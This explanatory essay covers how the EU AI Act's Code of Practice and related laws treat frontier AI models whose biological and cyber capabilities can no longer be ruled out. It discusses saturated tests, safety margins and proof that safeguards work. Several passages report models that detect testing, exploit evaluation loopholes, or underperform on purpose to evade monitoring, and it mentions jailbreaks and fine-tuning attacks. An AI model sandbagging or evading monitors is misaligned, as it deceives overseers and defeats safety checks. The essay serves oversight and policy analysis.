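# Regulatory obligations for AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded

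## When tests can no longer show that a model is incapable

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many kinds of intellectual work, from writing software to finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, while EU law presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Skills that help a biologist or a network administrator could also help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and several governments have responded with rules. The main ones are the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and a US federal order of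 June 2026.

Until about 2025, developers could point to tests showing that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. For many leading models, this stopped being possible first in biology and then, during 2026, in cybersecurity. Developers now argue that their safeguards keep a capable model from causing harm. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, checking who holds an account, and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run the model).

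### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a typical set of these tests. A system card is a developer's report on its tests and safeguards, published when it releases a model, and ChatGPT agent was a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and run code. For much of the biology testing, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse, to find out what the model could do without refusals.

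One test had 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question introduced a gross error into the protocol, described the failed result and asked for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test, and every model scored below their median of 42%. Another test had 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and every model, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 hacking puzzles and two simulated networks. Without help, no model got far into the more realistic network, which imitated a small online retailer's.

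### The inability argument

From low scores on such tests a developer can build an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, gives its standard structure. The claim is that the model could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even if its weights were public and all restrictions were gone. The support runs roughly as follows:

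1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how someone could use an unrestricted model to cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training aimed at passing them.
4. That further training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, including after it learns or people modify it.
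6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real users and the model itself would be.

The inability argument is appealing because it does not depend on safeguards. If a thief copies the weights of a model that cannot help with a weapon, the stolen copy cannot help with one either. In late 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) said that developers relied primarily on inability. A month earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that this would not last. If capabilities kept growing, models would cross the thresholds, and developers would then have to argue that nobody could use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

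### Why saturation breaks it

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, or one model from another. Step 3 is then false, and the inability argument no longer holds. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the harm, but one that passes them may still be unable to, because a real attack includes work that no question set covers.

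Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports, for example, results from a virology test with images. The experts who set the baseline averaged 0.221, while Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, scored 0.55 and 0.59. All three models are far above the mark that was supposed to signal concern. On an older implementation of the same test, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5, by 0.59 to 0.56, so a technical update was enough to reverse their order.

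Developers respond by writing harder tests, which help in comparing models. These tests do less to support the inability argument, because step 2 requires that the proxy task be no harder than causing the harm. A model can fail questions that only a few biologists in the world could answer and still be of real use to a beginner.

Low scores have also become weaker evidence that a model is incapable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding bears on step 4, but it shows what the model can do under instruction, and Anthropic's monitoring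 found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming.

### The precautionary declarations of 2025

Two companies faced this problem within a few months of each other. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, "AI Safety Level 3", and explained in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed them. As Anthropic described its internal policy, the stricter protections apply when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had been able to conclude that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

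The new measures were narrowly aimed at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers (smaller models that watch inputs and outputs) block such material in real time, and a bounty programme pays people who find ways round them. More than 100 security controls protect the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also stated that it had ruled out the need for the next level up, so it was still relying on the inability argument, but at a higher threshold.

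OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. It rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but would treat it as High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could take a model past it even if no single gain looked important.

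The evidence in the card neither establishes that the model has the capability nor rules it out. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They saw substantial potential for it to speed up the work of graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, compressing days of research into minutes. They also found that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI still judged the same model to be below its High threshold, so the release relied on an inability argument for that risk and on safeguards for the other.

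These declarations mean that the evidence could not rule out a dangerous capability, not that the models were shown to have one. The practical response may be the same in both cases, but a rule that applies only once someone has established the capability would miss every model for which it remains uncertain.

### Where capability stands in 2026

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds in biology. A model has "CB-1" capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capability if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons of this kind.

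Anthropic is more confident about CB-1 in the September card's summary than in its detailed findings. It judges in the summary that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, but writes in the findings that full confidence is difficult, that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as having CB-1, and that the test results suggest the model "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic adds that where protections are already in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves testers' time, but it also means that the capability question may never be settled once the precaution has become routine.

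Anthropic's finding on CB-2 is still an inability argument, held "with some uncertainty" and based largely on human judgement. Biology experts who planned catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist's. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. In a less reassuring exercise, teams of biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. An outside review by MCNAIR singled out the dependence on labour-intensive human evaluations.

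The change came faster in cybersecurity. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability in an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) now states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

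Within four weeks, the assessment of the same model changed from "not ruled out" to "found present", and OpenAI then released it to customers. OpenAI had said beforehand that it would limit access to the most advanced cyber functions. An inability argument was impossible for that release, at least for cyber attack, so its safety depended entirely on the safeguards.

### What a regulator now has to judge

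When tests could show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, a regulator could rely on the scores. Now the regulator has to judge whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Capability tests cannot show whether a model's safeguards work. Fable 5.1, which is available to the public, and Mythos 5.1, which is limited to vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A regulator who looked only at what the weights can do would find no difference between them. Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date sooner than evidence about capabilities. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its restrictions). Someone who stole the weights would also have the model without most of its filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli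 and colleagues, 2026) refers to models with biochemical misuse capabilities whose safeguards people can "consistently" circumvent.

The second question is only partly technical. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from CB-1 capability as low but not negligible. Benchmarks cannot settle whether that is low enough, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return.

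Rules can deal with a model whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded in three main ways. Under a demonstration regime, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable before proceeding. Under a disclosure regime, the developer must publish its methods and findings truthfully, but the law sets no required level of safety. In testing without a veto, a government body examines the model, often before release, but cannot block it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. A demonstration regime would have required OpenAI to justify any release. A disclosure regime would have required it to describe the doubt and the safeguards honestly. Government testers without a veto could have told OpenAI that the safeguards were weak, but OpenAI could still have released the model.

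Actual rules mix these forms. Under the EU Code, as Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarise it, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must not put the model on the market. That sounds like a demonstration regime, but the developer also defines the criteria for acceptance. Labels alone therefore settle little, and four questions get further:

- What triggers a duty? A threshold of training computation applies whatever the tests show. A capability threshold depends on the very tests that have become unreliable, unless doubt is enough to trigger it.
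- Who sets the standard? Someone has to decide how strong the safeguards must be and how much risk may remain.
- Who checks the claim? It could be the developer's own staff, outside testers whom the developer picks, or an official with a right to see the evidence.
- Who can stop a release, and can they do so beforehand or only after the model is out?

Anthropic and OpenAI relied almost entirely on their own policies in the precautionary decisions of 2025. They wrote the thresholds, chose the safeguards, ran most of the tests or invited the people who did, and decided to release the models.

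## How the EU code makes a developer decide whether risk is acceptable

The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, briefly sets out four duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning the company that puts the model on the market. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

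Article 55(1) does not specify how much risk may remain. A provider that assessed a risk, reduced it a little and released the model could argue that it had complied. Article 55 has no test of acceptability like the one the Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as employment and law enforcement. For those systems, paragraph 5 of *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires measures that leave a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable".

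The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets the test for the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta is not on the list. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that the Commission requests. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to show the Commission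 "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It still has to assess and mitigate risks, but it has not promised to apply the Code's acceptability test.

On a cautious reading, following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still reject it. Article 55(2) uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, and the Code's list of objectives includes a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) nevertheless describe such a presumption for companies that follow the Code.

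These duties apply to the most advanced models, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability in them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In a statement reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's page *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

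### The order of the steps

Before a model goes on the market, a signatory must complete a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm (Commitment 2).
2. Analyse each risk through research, testing and modelling, and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Commitment 3).
3. Determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable (Measure 4.1).
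4. Proceed if the answer is yes. Otherwise hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and start again from step 1 (Measure 4.2).

The criteria for step 3 come from the Safety and Security Framework, a document that Commitment 1 requires. In it the company sets out its risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards each tier requires. For each risk with tiers, the company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

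The company must have approved this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it will usually have seen many of the model's test results, so it could set or change a tier after seeing those results. The Code does not forbid this, but it requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and the company must send the AI Office the framework's full text within five business days of approval.

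Assessment continues after release. The company runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or time, and it monitors how people use the model. It repeats the full process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risk is acceptable no longer holds. It must also repeat the process at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

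### The risks that every signatory must assess

One of the two ways a signatory identifies risks is by compiling its own list. It starts with broad types of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then picks out the systemic ones. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

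The company has some discretion over that list. It has none over four "specified" risks, which it must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
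- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

This list was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes tension during drafting between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted to give equal attention to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The broad types of risk cover both groups' concerns, but the four compulsory risks come largely from the first group's and include fundamental rights only under manipulation.

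A company must assess all four risks, so it cannot leave out biology or hacking even if its model did badly in early tests. Low scores may matter later, when the company judges how large the risk is.

### From testing to an estimate

In the analysis, the company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts. It then tests the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice. The methods can include question sets, attacks by red teams, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find abilities nobody thought to look for.

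The Code also regulates elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, since a low score may only reflect weak prompts or missing tools. Signatories must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. They must test the model with the kind of tools it is likely to have in use, and minimise the chance that it deceives testers by deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

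Next the company models how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be numerical, such as a probability range paired with a range of damage in euros, or it may be a word, such as "moderate" or "critical", which are among the Code's own examples. Two companies could therefore both comply with the Code even if no one could compare their estimates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certifying AI systems, argues that no major regulatory framework has yet specified acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Code fits that description because it requires each company to have measurable tiers but does not specify where any tier should begin.

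### What a tier has to look like

The code requires tiers for the four specified risks. A company may use other acceptance criteria only for additional risks it has identified itself, and only if tiers do not suit them. It cannot drop capability tiers in biology just because the biology tests have become hard to interpret.

Under Measure 4.1, a company must define its risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

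Under the first requirement, a model's capability tier depends on what the model can do. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on what could keep those capabilities from causing harm. In the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests about pathogens therefore does not move it to a lower tier, since a version without the refusals has the same knowledge.

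The company commits to applying the safeguards it has assigned to a tier when a model's capabilities reach that tier. Reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. The company has to justify how using the tiers in this way ensures that the risk is acceptable.

It is less clear how precise a measurable tier must be. For example, no single score can show whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold of significant help with known weapons. An uplift study could provide evidence, however, and the Code accepts such studies as a method. A sensible reading is that the company must say in advance which results would count as reaching the tier, because "measurable" would otherwise add very little.

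### The tier that the model has not reached

The third requirement seems meant to make the company plan for capabilities its model does not yet have. If there is always a higher tier, the company has to decide what it would do at that tier before the model reaches it. The framework's forecasts have the same purpose, since they give the company and the AI Office some warning.

This requirement is hard to apply to a model whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded, because the code does not state how certain a company must be that the model has not reached a tier. On a lenient reading, it is enough that no test has shown the model to have reached it. On a strict reading, the company needs positive evidence that the model falls short, which saturated tests no longer provide.

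A developer that is unsure whether its model has reached a risk tier can treat that tier as reached and define a higher one, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 before the Code was published. This meets the Code's requirement to define at least one tier the model has not reached, and the developer can still argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the higher tier.

That works as long as the evidence can rule out a higher level. GPT-6 Astra already meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. If OpenAI uses its own thresholds as tiers under the Code and has none above Critical, it needs to add a higher one for cyber offence.

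A company could formally meet the requirement for a new tier by setting it so high that no model would reach it for years, for instance at the point where a model carries out a biological attack with no human help. Everything between today's models and that point would then fall into a single tier with a single set of safeguards. The Code guards against this by requiring tiers to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Under that definition, a tier that never affects a decision would be hard to defend, but someone would have to challenge it.

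The opposite problem arises when a model is close to the next tier and the only available test is saturated. A high score then shows that the model has passed the lower tiers, but not how far beyond them it could go. The company has to use another kind of measurement, which tends to be slower and to depend more on judgement. Anthropic relied on this kind of measurement to find that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, its higher biology threshold. The finding may be correct, but it is harder for an outsider to repeat than a test score.

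Saturation also makes a shortcut in the Code less reliable. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, which releases the company from some duties, including the duty to bring in independent evaluators. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. But two models can have equal scores on a saturated benchmark and quite different abilities. The nearly equal virology scores of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, for example, could hide such a difference. When a benchmark is saturated, the shortcut's reliability therefore depends almost entirely on the requirements that the company have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased and that it allow for measurement error.

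### The safety margin

When a company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty that the margin must account for.

The risk may grow after the assessment if people give the model new tools or more computing time, or if the company trains it further. A model just below a tier when tested may be above it some months later.

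The assessment may also be wrong. As examples, the Code cites tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The second is useful because the company can check it. If its earlier estimates were regularly too low, it has reason to expect the same this time and to widen the margin.

Finally, the safeguards may fail because users get around them, someone switches them off, or the model subverts them. This part of the margin matters most once a model has reached a dangerous tier, because the company then relies on the safeguards.

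The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no figure. One figure would be hard to apply to every test, because a ten-point difference may be trivial on one and enormous on another. The Code leaves the company to choose both the tier and how far to stay from it. Whether companies should set their own criteria is disputed, but the choice of margin is at least visible, because the company must give details of it in the Model Report, the document in which it justifies its decision to the AI Office.

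### What happens when the company is unsure

Two recitals in the Code deal with doubt. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a legal text's aims, and in the Code they guide how to read the commitments.

Recital (a) states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method is enough for risk to be "conclusively ruled out". A company with a small, weak model might manage this with a simple test. A company that cannot exclude a dangerous capability cannot rely on this exception and will usually need the best available methods. The recital does not prohibit such a company from releasing its model, nor does it require a company to rule out all risk before proceeding.

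Recital (g) recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where the "lack or quality of scientific data" does not yet permit a complete assessment. In general terms, this principle supports acting against a serious threat before the science is settled, which fits the situation in biology and cybersecurity rather well. But the recital concludes only that companies should take account of trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It does not say that a company must treat a doubtful tier as reached. There is a good argument for that result, but it requires combining recital (g) with recital (i), which calls for a reading of the Code that serves its purpose, and with the duty to keep an appropriate margin.

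Measure 4.2 of the Code applies whenever risks "are not determined to be acceptable", so a developer may proceed only after finding that the risks are acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* summarises the rule more narrowly, as applying where risks "are found to be unacceptable". If a company studies its model and cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable, the Code bars it from proceeding, but the rule as summarised would not.

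The Code is a demonstration regime because a company must conclude that the risk from its model is acceptable before proceeding, even though it applies its own criteria. A company that is unsure whether its model has a dangerous capability can still proceed if it concludes that the risk would be acceptable even with that capability.

If a developer has not determined that the risk is acceptable, or can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going any further. Depending on what is necessary, it may keep the model off the market, restrict who can use it or how, or withdraw a model that is already out. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

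The rule covers development and use as well as release. In August 2026, OpenAI, a signatory, paused some internal work on Astra and presented the pause as its own decision. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory in that position must determine that the risk of continuing development is acceptable, even if it does not plan to release the model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company tests hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and its framework has a tier that begins at 60. Its new model has a raw score of 52, so the company could argue that the model lacks the capability.

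The testers, however, believe that better elicitation could add 10 points. Skilled attackers might write better prompts, for example, or connect the model to better tools. Let *s* be the measured score, *e* the possible gain from better elicitation, *g* the possible gain from later improvements and *T* the score at which the tier begins. The company should then count the tier as reached if

*s* + *e* + *g* ≥ *T*.

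Here 52 + 10 = 62, which is above 60 even with nothing added for later improvements. The Code does not prescribe this formula, but it does require the company to take both kinds of uncertainty into account. The result depends heavily on the allowances:

| Allowance for elicitation (*e*) | Allowance for later gains (*g*) | Adjusted score | Tier at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52 | Not reached |
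| 5 | 0 | 57 | Not reached |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | Reached |
| 10 | 0 | 62 | Reached |

With an allowance of 5 points for elicitation and none for later gains, the same model with the same score stays below the tier. A company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards would have a motive to choose 5. Its record with earlier models could show whether that is reasonable. If outside users had got 6, 9 and 12 points more out of its last three models than its testers had, an allowance of 5 would have been too small every time, and an allowance of 10 would have been too small once.

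The company also needs a tier that the model has not reached. If the next tier begins at 80, the model's adjusted score of 62 is well below it, and the company can still make an inability argument for that tier. If the model had scored 94, it would have reached both tiers, and the company would have to define a third. The company would probably also need a different test, because only six points would be left on the scale.

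For the tier at 60, the score of 52 is no longer a reason to release the model. The company adds the safeguards its framework assigns to that tier, perhaps a request filter and checks on account holders, and repeats the assessment. The second assessment can lower only the estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm, not the model's score, because the filter does not change what the model can do.

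The safety margin also applies to the estimate of how well the filter works. Suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests in testing, but a new jailbreak cuts that to 90. Ten requests now get through instead of one, producing ten times as many harmful answers. If such a jailbreak is plausible, the company has to judge whether the risk would still be acceptable with the weaker filter, which requires evidence of how well the filter resists attacks.

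## What the EU code asks as proof that safeguards work

A developer that can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in its model has to show that its safeguards work. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safeguards on how a model behaves and who can use it. Measure 5.1 requires these safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases and distributes the model.

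Adversarial pressure means people are trying to defeat the safeguard. Samwald and colleagues give jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further so that it stops refusing. This is a particular problem when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can then run the model on their own machines, where the company can't filter requests or close accounts. Safeguards that are adequate for a chatbot may therefore be useless when the same model can be downloaded.

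The Code's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters, limits on access and filtering the training data, but a company may choose others. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, lists much the same measures as current practice among developers.

The Code gives no figure for "sufficiently robust", and a filter's average success rate can mislead. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries *n* differently worded requests gets at least one past it with probability

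1 − 0.99ⁿ,

assuming that the attempts are independent. That is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. In practice attackers learn from their failures, which helps them, but the company may close their account after the first few attempts. The evidence therefore has to cover account checks and monitoring as well as the filter. Today's evaluations largely leave these out, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), which also finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

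Filters do not protect weights once they are stolen, so Commitment 6 requires companies to guard against theft. A company must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

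### How hard the company must test

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard.

Suppose a company measures risk on its own scale and accepts anything up to 5. With safeguards, its small and large models both score 2. Without them, the small model scores 3 and the large one scores 400. If every safeguard failed, only the small model would stay within the limit. A brief check of the safeguards might be enough for the small model. For the large model, the company would need to make long and determined attempts to break them, because its decision to accept the risk rests almost entirely on the safeguards working.

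The company must consider how far its safeguards work as planned and how far anyone has circumvented or disabled them. It must also consider how likely their effectiveness is to change, so a good result on the day of the test is not enough. The Code's general standards for evaluations also apply, including the requirement that results be free of methodological flaws, for which one of the Code's examples is keeping test data out of training. If a company tested its filter on the same jailbreaks it had used to train it, the score would overstate how well the filter works.

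Testers must match the skill of likely attackers, so the company's own risk scenarios affect how hard the test is. If the scenario involves a beginner typing questions into a chatbot, testers can meet the requirement with modest effort. If it involves a well-funded group with its own engineers, they may have to build software around the model or fine-tune it. A company can therefore make the test easier by leaving the skilled group out of its scenarios.

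Small choices in elicitation can change a result considerably. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, gives examples of what they report. These include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score about 67% on pass@5 if its attempts were independent.

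A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, but in a capability test it can hide something the model is able to do. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires the company to give its evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams also need enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

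### What goes into the Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. For a model whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded, the most useful evidence is probably the comparison that Measure 7.3 requires between the risk with the company's safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited".

In the example of the large model, this comparison would show the AI Office the drop from 400 to 2, and so how much depends on the safeguards. It would show much less if the company expressed its estimates in words, as the Code allows, because a change from "critical" to "moderate" could mean a large reduction or a small one.

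The company must also describe all its safeguards, how they meet the robustness requirement, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour may make future instances of that behaviour harder to identify. The model may have learned to avoid little beyond the examples it was trained on.

The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risk and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are very few for judging a safeguard, since they would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time if 1% of the model's answers were harmful. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also include any record of a test run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

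Some companies offer one model with different safeguards for different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe each version and how their safeguards and risks differ. This matters for trusted-access programmes, which offer vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that evaluations cover these programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. It also finds that the AI Office has trouble comparing companies' biological evaluations because their methods, baselines and formats differ. The Code allows these differences, since it gives companies considerable discretion over all three.

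Under Measure 7.5, the company must report material changes that affect how the AI Office should understand the risks. For example, a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may become harder for people to read. Safeguards that depend on reading it would then be less reliable.

Companies that have signed the Code must describe in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Code does not expressly require the report to explain why testing stopped when it did. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies do not have to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but this is only partly right for signatories.

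### When the company has to reopen its case

The company must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on a filter, one condition might be that someone publishes a jailbreak that reliably gets past it. Under Measure 7.6, a company must repeat its assessment and update the report if there are reasonable grounds for doubt, and the occurrence of a listed condition is one example of such grounds.

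The Code also gives these examples:

- The model's abilities or tendencies change, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People use the model differently, or build it into different products.
- A serious incident or a near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- New developments undermine the earlier tests, or testing methods improve materially.

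The company cannot look only at its own models, because an incident involving a competitor's similar model may count. Better testing methods could matter a great deal where an existing test is saturated and no longer separates models. If researchers publish a harder biology test that does separate them, a company whose justification relied on the old test may have to revisit that justification.

The deadline for the update depends on what prompts it. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it puts the changed version on the market. If a jailbreak or an incident undermines the justification, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Measure 7.6 does not require it to withdraw the model in the meantime. The acceptability rule in Measure 4.2 may require withdrawal, but it is unclear whether an earlier determination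 still counts once its justification has failed. To avoid this problem, a company could decide in advance which features it would switch off.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The company's own staff run many of these tests, but Appendix 3.5 also requires the company to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. This external testing is part of the full assessment, so the first round comes before release.

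External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to access. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission. The Code does not specify how much of the testing outsiders must do or make their conclusions binding. The company only has to state in its Model Report whether and how their input informed the decision to proceed, and include any available reports from them, within the limits of confidentiality.

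A company can go without external evaluators for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is when the company cannot find qualified evaluators, provided that it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any it identified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, welcomes the requirement for independent assessments but warns of potential loopholes.

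The first draft of the Code named the regulator, the AI Office, as one possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the final text, the company appoints the evaluators.

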